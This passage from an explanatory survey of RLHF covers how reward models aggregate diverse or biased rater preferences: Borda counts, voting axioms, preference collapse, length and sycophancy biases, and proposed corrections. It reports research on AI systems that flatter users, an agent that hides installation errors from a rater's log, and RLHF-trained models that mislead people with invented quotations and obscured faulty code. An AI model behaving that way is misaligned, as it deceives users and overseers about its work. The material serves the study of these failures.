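The fit can go wrong even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average reward in every pair, as a second example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Response a is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone, so the averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. If everyone who values a at 10 also values b at 3, then 60% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. The Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and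 0.33 for c, so the reward model puts b first.

Giving less weight to strong preferences is sometimes an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. The model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing a over b is

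Φ([m(a) − m(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)).

The other version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution suggests that raters judge the response by different standards. More data would not narrow it, because the spread reflects disagreement among raters, not uncertainty about an estimate.

The researchers tested the method in 2023 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using Llama-2-7B. In the original data, the prompt usually shows which standard applies, because most of the harmlessness prompts try to provoke harmful behaviour. To hide the standard, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. The model then had to learn from the mixed labels without knowing which standard each label followed.

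They also collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one that complied with the jailbreak. The table shows how often each reward model gave the harmful response the higher score, and how often it agreed with human raters about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
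|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each response by the first percentile of its learned distribution reduced the number of jailbreak failures from 47 pairs to 25 and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. The response would almost certainly exceed this score whichever standard a rater applied. Learning a distribution did not help by itself, since the mean scores did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model.

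The distributions also showed that the labels followed mixed standards. In the normal version, the text of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

The experiment shows that a model can detect a conflict between two standards without being told about it. However, the researchers had created that conflict, and they scored existing responses but did not train a chatbot on the new reward. A first-percentile score also penalises any response that divides raters, which could include frank medical advice as well as instructions for a crime.

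### Strategic answers and voting axioms

The link to Borda count lets us apply results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. One long-known result is that voters under Borda count can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Suppose 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, A, C. If each rater judges every pair without mistakes, A wins 160 comparisons, B wins 140 and C wins none. If the 40 pretend to prefer C to A, A's total falls to 120 while B still has 140, so the reward model scores B highest. C wins only 40 comparisons, so these raters run little risk of ending up with a response they dislike.

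A paid contractor has little reason to do this and can't see how others vote. Users who supply feedback on a public chatbot may have more reason, especially if they can coordinate. Deciding each pair by majority vote would defeat this strategy, because A would still beat both of the others 60 to 40. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s shows that under any deterministic rule for choosing among three or more possible winners, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless one voter dictates the result.

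The same totals are a problem even if every rater is honest. Suppose the 40 raters do rank the responses B, C, A. Then 60% of raters rank A first, so A beats each of the others by majority vote, but the reward model puts B first. This violates majority consistency, the principle that a response most voters rank first should win. Removing C from the dataset would put A back ahead of B, so the order of two responses can depend on which others the developer included.

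We can still defend the result, since B is the first or second choice of every rater and A is the last choice of 40. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of ranking three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that the order of two options should not depend on a third. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains the theorem for AI developers. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao and colleagues list several such conditions that RLHF fails, but failing one doesn't show that a better rule exists.

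A reward model that contradicts a unanimous preference is harder to excuse. This can't happen under the conditions of the Borda theorem if each rater has a consistent ranking. When everyone ranks a above b, anyone who prefers b to a third response also prefers a to it, so a has the higher Borda count. But in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) found that when rewards are weighted sums of a response's features, Bradley–Terry and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms, including Pareto optimality, which says that a response everyone prefers to another must score higher.

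For example, suppose 80% of raters always choose the more helpful response and 20% always choose the safer one. In half the comparisons, one response is 1 point more helpful and 10 points less safe than the other. In the other half, one is 10 points more helpful and 1 point less safe. The more helpful response wins 80% of the time in both, so the Bradley–Terry reward gap should be ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in both. If the reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, the only weights that produce these gaps are 0.126 for helpfulness and −0.126 for safety. The fit treats safety as undesirable because the more helpful response won just as often when it was much less safe as when it was slightly less safe. A new response that is 1 point more helpful and 2 points safer than another would score 0.126 lower, even though every rater would prefer it.

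The final layer of a typical reward model also computes a weighted sum, but the network can learn the features that go into it, so we can't tell from this result how often real reward models fail. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat written principles as voters, which a developer might do when an AI system judges responses against a constitution. They ask whether more flexible rewards or different comparison data can prevent Pareto violations, and based on their results, they recommend designing the dataset to avoid them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that even a polynomial function of the features may be unable to represent the ranking the raters collectively want.

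### How much average reward the methods lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage in average reward. It assumes that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own reward function and a common β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward of the policy the method learns. In the financial-aid example with error-free raters, the ratio would be 2.72/0.80, or 3.4.

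They prove that Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats, has a distortion of about β/2 when β is large. No method that learns from such comparisons can guarantee a lower distortion. For RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization, the distortion is at least about β even without a KL constraint. With the constraint, it can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on how the developer samples pairs. If β is 20, for example, the worst-case loss is a factor of about 10 for Nash learning and at least about 20 for RLHF.

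The bounds grow with β because, as the table above shows, more decisive raters reveal less about how much they care. The bounds are worst cases, so they don't measure how much RLHF loses with ordinary users. They are also ratios of rewards, which make sense only if everyone's scale has a meaningful zero. Still, they give a reason to prefer Nash learning even if no individual has cyclic preferences.

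### What anonymous pairs leave out

Suppose 80% of raters prefer a to b by 1 unit of reward and 20% prefer b to a by 10. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, a wins 58% of comparisons, although b's average reward is higher by 1.2. If every rater instead preferred a by 0.34, the comparison data would be the same, but a would have the higher average reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average rewards from such data when raters make no mistakes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to any choice formula in which the probability of choosing a response varies continuously with the reward gap, provided there are at least two types of rater. Bradley–Terry is one such formula, so adding noise doesn't remove the problem in general.

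Pairwise comparisons also don't reveal which types of rater exist. Suppose half the raters in one population rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Each response wins half its comparisons with each of the others. The same is true in a second population where half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. But A is the first choice of half the raters in the first population and of nobody in the second. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying hidden rater types requires rankings of at least three responses.

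InstructGPT's original data contained rankings of several responses, but the pairwise loss depends only on how often each response beats each other one, so the extra information in the rankings doesn't affect it. Those frequencies are enough to compute the Borda count and the Copeland rule, but not a rule such as plurality voting, which counts first choices.

Shirali and colleagues show how the missing information affects a policy, using an example about summaries. There are three equally common types of rater, with these rewards:

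| Type of rater | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so Direct Preference Optimization favours it. The fitted reward gap is 0.013, which with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the medium summary over either of the others by only 1.14. Training on the average reward would instead multiply the odds of the short or long summary over the medium one by 28. The harm here is mainly that the policy does not reflect a real difference in average reward.

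Shirali and colleagues also looked for reversals in real opinions, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from how often each group gave each answer. Changing how often each answer appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136, even though the average reward would stay the same. Survey respondents are describing themselves rather than judging chatbot responses, so these figures only suggest how common the problem might be in preference data.

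The average reward is easier to learn when the developer knows something about the raters. With two comparisons from each person, a developer can estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person. Shirali and colleagues use that variance to correct the loss of Direct Preference Optimization. The correction is approximate and is least reliable when a few people care far more than everyone else, as in the financial-aid example.

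If raters of every type judge each pair, keeping only the pairs on which all types agree makes it possible to recover the average reward gap exactly. For a rater with reward gap d between a and b, the odds of choosing a are exp(d). If the raters choose independently, the odds that they all choose a rather than all choose b are the product of their individual odds, which is the exponential of the sum of their gaps. In the example above, the medium summary's gaps over the long one are −3, 1 and 1. The three types agree on the medium summary 2.5% of the time and on the long one 6.9% of the time, which gives odds of exp(−1) for the medium summary. The logarithm of these odds, divided by three, is the average gap of −0.33.

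But this discards 91% of the data in the example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and recovers the right answer must discard all disagreements. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores avoids this waste but requires more computing and storage.

They tested the agreement method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, who liked long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model correctly ordered 89.6% of test pairs by average reward, compared with 93.9% for the agreement method. For policies trained directly on comparisons, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The researchers resampled the simulated raters' answers to each pair until all three agreed, so the test did not account for the data the method would otherwise discard. Real raters would have to answer many more questions.

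### Preference collapse

Even if the reward model has learned exactly how many raters prefer each response, the policy's responses may not reflect a minority's preferences. If 51% of raters prefer *a* to *b* and the developer maximises reward without a penalty, the policy always writes *a*.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the KL penalty doesn't solve this. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds by exp(gap/λ), so it matches the raters' preferences in general only if λ = 1 and the starting model writes every response equally often. If 60% of raters prefer a to b, then the policy writes a, out of the times it writes either response, as follows:

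| Starting model's share for a | Policy with λ = 1 | Policy with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.98% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one response almost disappears, preference collapse. In experiments with the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they found that the starting model usually gave one of two responses nearly all the probability. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible, since each additional word makes a response less probable.

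Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that training maximises r(x, y) − log π(y | x). The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(x, y)), and its odds of producing one response rather than another equal the raters' odds of preferring that response. The remedy made OPT-1.3B write gibberish when applied to all possible text, so the researchers applied it only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. The KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method was designed to reduce this divergence, so the drop doesn't show that users would prefer the results.

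Matching the raters' shares is also desirable only for some kinds of disagreement. If 16% of raters choose a response with a false date because they didn't check it, a policy that matched them would give the false date 16% of the time. For a question about which novel to read, the same policy would usefully vary its suggestions. A developer needs to know why raters disagree to decide whether to match their shares. Matching doesn't recover anything lost by pooling either. In the financial-aid example with error-free raters, the policy would mention aid in 20% of its responses to everyone, including the students who need it.

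### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in what they require from the data and in who benefits:

| Method | Rater data needed | Whose preferences it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry score | Anonymous pairs | Those of raters whose favourites also beat most other responses |
| Cautious score from distributional preference learning | Anonymous pairs | Those of raters who object most to a response |
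| Majority vote on each pair | Several raters for each pair | The majority's, however weak |
| Mixture of rater types | Rankings, or several choices linked to each rater | No group's, until the developer decides how to combine them |
| Personalised reward | Choices linked to raters, and information about the current user | The current user's |
| Average of personalised rewards | Choices linked to raters | Those of people with large reward gaps or very consistent choices |
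| Max-min objective | Choices linked to groups, and a common zero for their rewards | Those of the group that would otherwise do worst |

A mixture model assumes there are a few types of rater and estimates each type's reward and the probability that a given rater belongs to each type. The recent method EM-DPO alternates between these two estimates and trains a policy for each type. Shirali and colleagues note that it is complicated and has no guarantees. A mixture also leaves the developer with several rewards and no rule for choosing between them.

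Personalisation avoids the choice by giving each user a different policy. In the financial-aid example, it would tell low-income students about grants and give other students other content. The chatbot must then learn something about the user's income, which a new user may not have provided. Shirali and colleagues also mention cases where a single policy is preferable, such as when widely accepted standards of truth or safety should override individual preferences.

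When one policy must serve everyone, maximising the average reward can lead to very different choices from a max-min objective, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Both would choose the aid information in our example. But suppose the 80% valued the other content at 1 and the aid information at 0.3, while the 20% valued them at 0 and 0.2. The other content would then have the higher average reward, 0.80 against 0.28, but a max-min objective would choose the aid information because it raises the lowest reward from 0 to 0.2. Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors proposed this objective for RLHF in 2024 to protect minorities, and it protects them no matter how small the minority is or how little the minority gains.

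Max-min also depends on where each group's rewards have their zero, which choices can't reveal. Suppose one group values a and b at 3 and 1, and another values them at 0 and 2. The lowest reward is 0 for a and 1 for b, so b wins. Adding 5 to both of the second group's rewards changes none of its choices, but the lowest rewards become 3 and 1, so a wins. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average gives an order that doesn't depend on such constants. This favors averaging only if a developer has no independent way to set a common zero, such as treating a refusal to answer as worth 0 to everyone. Averaging in turn assumes that a unit of reward means the same for each person.

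Explicit voting rules don't need such comparisons between people. Ranked Pairs, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* describes, resolves a cycle by discarding the majority with the smallest margin. Like other majority-based rules, it would choose the other content over the financial-aid information in the earlier example, by 80 votes to 20, no matter how much the low-income students needed that information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* treats the choice among such methods as a choice between normative objectives, which more data can't settle.

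The data a developer collects still limits which objectives it can use. Recording an anonymous ID for each rater is easy when the comparisons are made, but the developer can't reconstruct the IDs afterwards. Without them, it mostly can't fit mixtures, personalised rewards or averages of those rewards. Even with them, these methods can learn only from differences between raters, so they would not correct an error that every rater makes.

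## Biases that raters share

Suppose all raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, except that they treat each extra word as if it added 0.01 to a response's reward. If one response is worse than another by 0.5 but 100 words longer, they judge it better by 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. They choose it σ(0.5) = 62% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.5 above the better response.

When raters share a bias, collecting more comparisons makes the developer more certain of the wrong gap. With a true gap of −0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 after 100 comparisons and from 0.46 to 0.54 after 10,000. Random mistakes are less harmful because, if everyone judges the same pairs, they shrink the fitted gaps but leave the better response ahead. A shared bias can reverse the order because it pushes every choice in the same direction.

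These raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, for a reward equal to the true one plus 0.01 per word, so the bias can't be detected from their choices alone. The product rule for odds holds, there are no cycles, and raters disagree only as much as random error would produce.

Training the policy then amplifies the error. With a KL coefficient of λ = 0.1, training on the true reward would divide the odds of the longer response by exp(5), or 148, but training on the learned reward multiplies them by 148. The policy can also write responses longer than any that raters saw. If the learned reward keeps rising linearly with length, 100 words of harmless padding add 1.0 to the score and multiply the odds by about 22,000. The main limit on this is that very long responses may be improbable under the starting model.

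### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of comparisons and then trained Llama-7B policies against them with PPO. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. Stack used upvotes on Stack Exchange answers instead of direct choices between them. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses and was told to make one unhelpful, so the labels required no raters.

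| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out labels | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length, for responses to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left when comparing responses of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

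The labels lean only slightly towards longer responses, but the learned scores follow length closely. On WebGPT, always picking the longer response agrees with the labels 5.7 percentage points more often than chance, and the reward model agrees with them 11.5 points more often than chance. Length could therefore account for about half of what the reward model learned. Singhal and colleagues also found that the reward models scored most pairs as nearly equal. When a model scored one response far above the other, it usually favoured the longer one, including when that was wrong.

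They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded responses for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, the policy trained only on length averaged 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from lengthening its answers with repetitive text, so it learned to write more descriptively.

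These results show that reward models rely heavily on length, but they don't show how much of the raters' preference for length is a mistake. A longer answer often contains more information. Suppose 100 extra words typically contain information worth 0.4, and raters add 0.6 because the answer looks thorough. The choices reveal only the total of 1.0, and a developer who removed all of it would undervalue informative answers.

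### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer sycophantic responses, meaning ones that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

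Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters chose, although raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, but a shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which multiplies the policy's odds by 11 when λ = 0.1. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, so the preference for agreement did not always outweigh the other features.

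Because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test examples. The last column below shows the paper's results converted into a reward gap, excluding pairs where both responses agreed with the user equally.

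| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response agreed more | Preferred response agreed less | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Crdworkers acting as the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

Much of this preference was appropriate. When the user made a valid factual claim, raters chose the response that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less, by margins of 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 percentage points in the three datasets. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margins were 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3 points. Raters in the third dataset slightly preferred correction, while Chatbot Arena users preferred agreement much more strongly than they did for valid facts. The bias therefore depends on the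 raters and the topic.

A reward model can learn to favour agreement even from unbiased raters. Suppose 80% of users' claims are true, and raters' reward for agreeing is 1 higher than for correcting when the claim is true and 1 lower when it is false. Under Bradley–Terry, the agreeing response wins 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 64% of comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones fits this average by scoring agreement 0.57 higher for all claims, including the false ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this kind of overgeneralisation in datasets where most claims are valid.

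Using an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model using AI judges whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played down those values. The researchers had selected values likely to cause the problem, so the result shows that the effect can occur but doesn't establish that it is typical.

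Sycophancy in a finished chatbot is also weak evidence about its raters. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 result that models from seven families agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user stated it as an opinion. But some of this behaviour may have causes other than preference training. In tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points just by placing a matching user profile before the question.

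The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed system involved a different kind of feedback, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company said it had added a reward based on these ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had looked positive, but they also measured what users liked.

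*Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF course lists thumbs-up ratings as an alternative to paired comparisons. When a rater compares two responses to one prompt, anything that affects both equally, such as the user's mood, cancels out, but a thumbs-up rating covers only one response, so those effects remain. The rollback therefore shows that optimising for users' approval can produce flattery, but it doesn't show how much a Bradley–Terry model trained on paired comparisons would have contributed.

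### Confident tone

A confident tone may affect which errors raters notice. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertiveness distorted people's judgments of how many factual errors a response contained, and that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. They also reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

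Raters with no taste for confident prose may still favor it because they have no time to check the answer and treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. That is reasonable if confident writers are usually right, but confidence stops being good evidence once training rewards a policy for sounding confident whether or not it is right.

### Raters who judge from partial evidence

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who doesn't see everything that happened. The rater forms beliefs from what they see, and is Boltzmann-rational about the reward they expect:

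P(a over b) = σ(β(expected reward given what the rater saw of a − expected reward given what the rater saw of b)).

A standard reward model fitted to raters' choices learns how good each response looks to the rater. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can run a command that hides error messages from the log the rater reads. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because a hidden fault takes longer to find. Not attempting the installation is worth 0.

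If the installation doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values this log at −0.6. With β = 1, they prefer it to a log with a visible error σ(4.4) ≈ 99% of the time, even though hiding an error is worse than showing it. They will favor the log with the visible error only if they think a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

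Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with a reference policy, the trained policy makes the rater overestimate its reward by more on average, and looks better as a result. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the policy gives up some true reward so that the rater underestimates its reward by less. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 with a silent log, 4 with a long log that the user doesn't want to read, and a skipped installation is worth 0. If the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or a skipped installation, they value it at only 2.5, so the reward model learns to score the long log higher.

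The main theorem in "When Your AIs Deceive You" assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It compares a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't best with one that is best but doesn't look best. For any policy, apparent reward minus true reward equals the rater's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. This difference is larger for the first policy, which has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward. Compared with the second policy, the first must therefore have a higher average overestimate (deceptive inflation), a lower average underestimate (overjustification), or both.

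If the developer knows what the rater believes, they can fit the rater's expected reward instead of assuming that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of the installation task. The corrected method found the best policy in three, while standard RLHF found it in none.

In the fourth version, the choices didn't contain enough information to determine the value of each outcome. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 4, each case could be worth 4, or success with suppression could be worth 8 and success without it 0. Training on the second pair of values would teach the agent to suppress errors, and no number of comparisons could rule that pair out. The theory predicted a similar ambiguity in one of the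 three successful versions, so the researchers attributed that success to luck.

### Wrong answers that raters approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice, and participants had three minutes to judge whether the choice was right. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The 45 participants included teachers, editors and computer science students, and they earned more for correct judgements.

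Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on human judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
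| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented quotations and argued more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the participants wrote. Participants spent slightly longer on these programs than on those the models wrote before training, but made more mistakes.

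Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in that paper's code. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't check an answer against it. The policy received a passage cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, according to GPT-4o. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy answered about 98% of questions with the same letter.

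They then gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the learned reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell did not return. They ran these tests only with the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and did not repeat the study with people.

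The original judgements still show that people with limited time can approve many more wrong answers after a model is trained on a flawed reward, but they don't show that this happens when the reward model has the information it needs. The programming result has fewer problems, though about a third of the prompts were cut short and the reward came from two simple tests instead of raters' choices. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

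### Lowering β for suspicious choices

Tiffany Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β to reduce the influence of biased labels. An AI judge estimates the probability D that bias influenced a choice, and the choice then gets

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with D = 0.3 got β = 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 got β = 0.05.

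They used questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an initial number. Each question had one correct and one biased answer. No raters took part. The researchers generated the labels, with three favouring the biased answer for each one favouring the correct answer in the main experiment. After training a reward model and then a policy, they measured how often the policy answered correctly:

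| Biased labels for each correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model had answered 42.4% correctly before training. The researchers also tried fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with three biased labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed below 2% with all three values, as expected, because a constant β only changes the unit of reward.

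We can work out when the method succeeds. Let d be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, and let β_c and β_b be the values of β for correct and biased labels. With three biased labels for each correct one, the log-likelihood is

3 log σ(−β_b d) + log σ(β_c d).

Its slope at d = 0 is (β_c − 3β_b)/2, so the correct answer gets the higher score only if β_c is more than three times β_b. With β_c = 0.95 and β_b = 0.05, it is 19 times as large. If 99 of every 100 labels were biased, β_c would have to be more than 99 times β_b.

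If the judge fails to detect the bias, β_c and β_b are about equal and the majority's preference prevails. Horter and colleagues observed this. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over training with fixed β. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, little better than guessing, the gain was one point or less.

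If every label shares the bias, the biased answer ranks higher under any positive β, and β = 0 ignores the labels entirely. Only a negative β would reverse the ranking. The method described earlier for finding reliably wrong raters takes the majority label as correct, so here it would count the biased answer as the right one.

Lowering β also differs from giving a choice less weight, because it can enlarge the fitted reward gap. Suppose three of a question's four labels favor the biased answer, and the judge decides that the question invites bias and gives all four β = 0.1. The best fit then puts the biased answer ahead by ln(3)/0.1, or about 11, instead of the 1.1 it would give at β = 1. A low β means that raters barely respond to reward, so a 75% majority implies a very large gap. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues based β only on the question, not on the answer chosen. The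 policy answered 9.4% of questions correctly, compared with 9.9% for fixed β.

The method also needed some information about the right answers. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to check the judge, and reversed its verdicts for biases where it was usually wrong. They chose θ and k by how well the reward model separated correct from biased answers. This would be harder for open-ended responses, where nobody has marked the right answer.

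### What each correction requires

Raters' choices alone don't separate reward from a bias that everyone shares, so each correction relies on outside knowledge:

| Correction | What the developer must know |
|---|---|
| Subtract a length term from the learned reward | How much of the raters' preference for length is a mistake |
| Balance the data so that longer responses win half the time | That better responses aren't longer on average |
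| Add pairs that differ only in one feature | Which features shouldn't matter, and how to change one without changing anything else |
| Lower β for suspicious choices | How to recognise a biased choice |
| Model the rater's beliefs | What the rater saw and what they concluded from it |
| Use better-informed raters | Who can judge the response correctly, and what information they need |

Length is easy to measure, but even so it is hard to correct for. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. They also tried adding pairs in which a response that had lost its original comparison beat a random response to a different prompt. This uses the fact that even a poor answer to the question is usually better than an answer to another question. The table shows each reward model's accuracy, followed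 by the correlation between its scores and length:

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing the data removed the correlation with length in two datasets but reduced accuracy in all three. The drop in accuracy may overstate the harm, because the held-out labels also favour longer responses, and a reward model that correctly ignored length would mispredict some of them. On Stack, AI judges preferred the policy trained with balanced data to the standard one 57% of the time, though its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD they preferred it only 44% of the time. Penalising length while training the policy worked less well, and with the penalty, training failed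 to increase the reward on two of the three datasets.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) makes a similar correction when evaluating chatbots. It fits a model of an AI judge's choices that includes the difference in length, then predicts what the judge would choose if that difference were zero. This removes the whole effect of length, including any part that reflects useful information.

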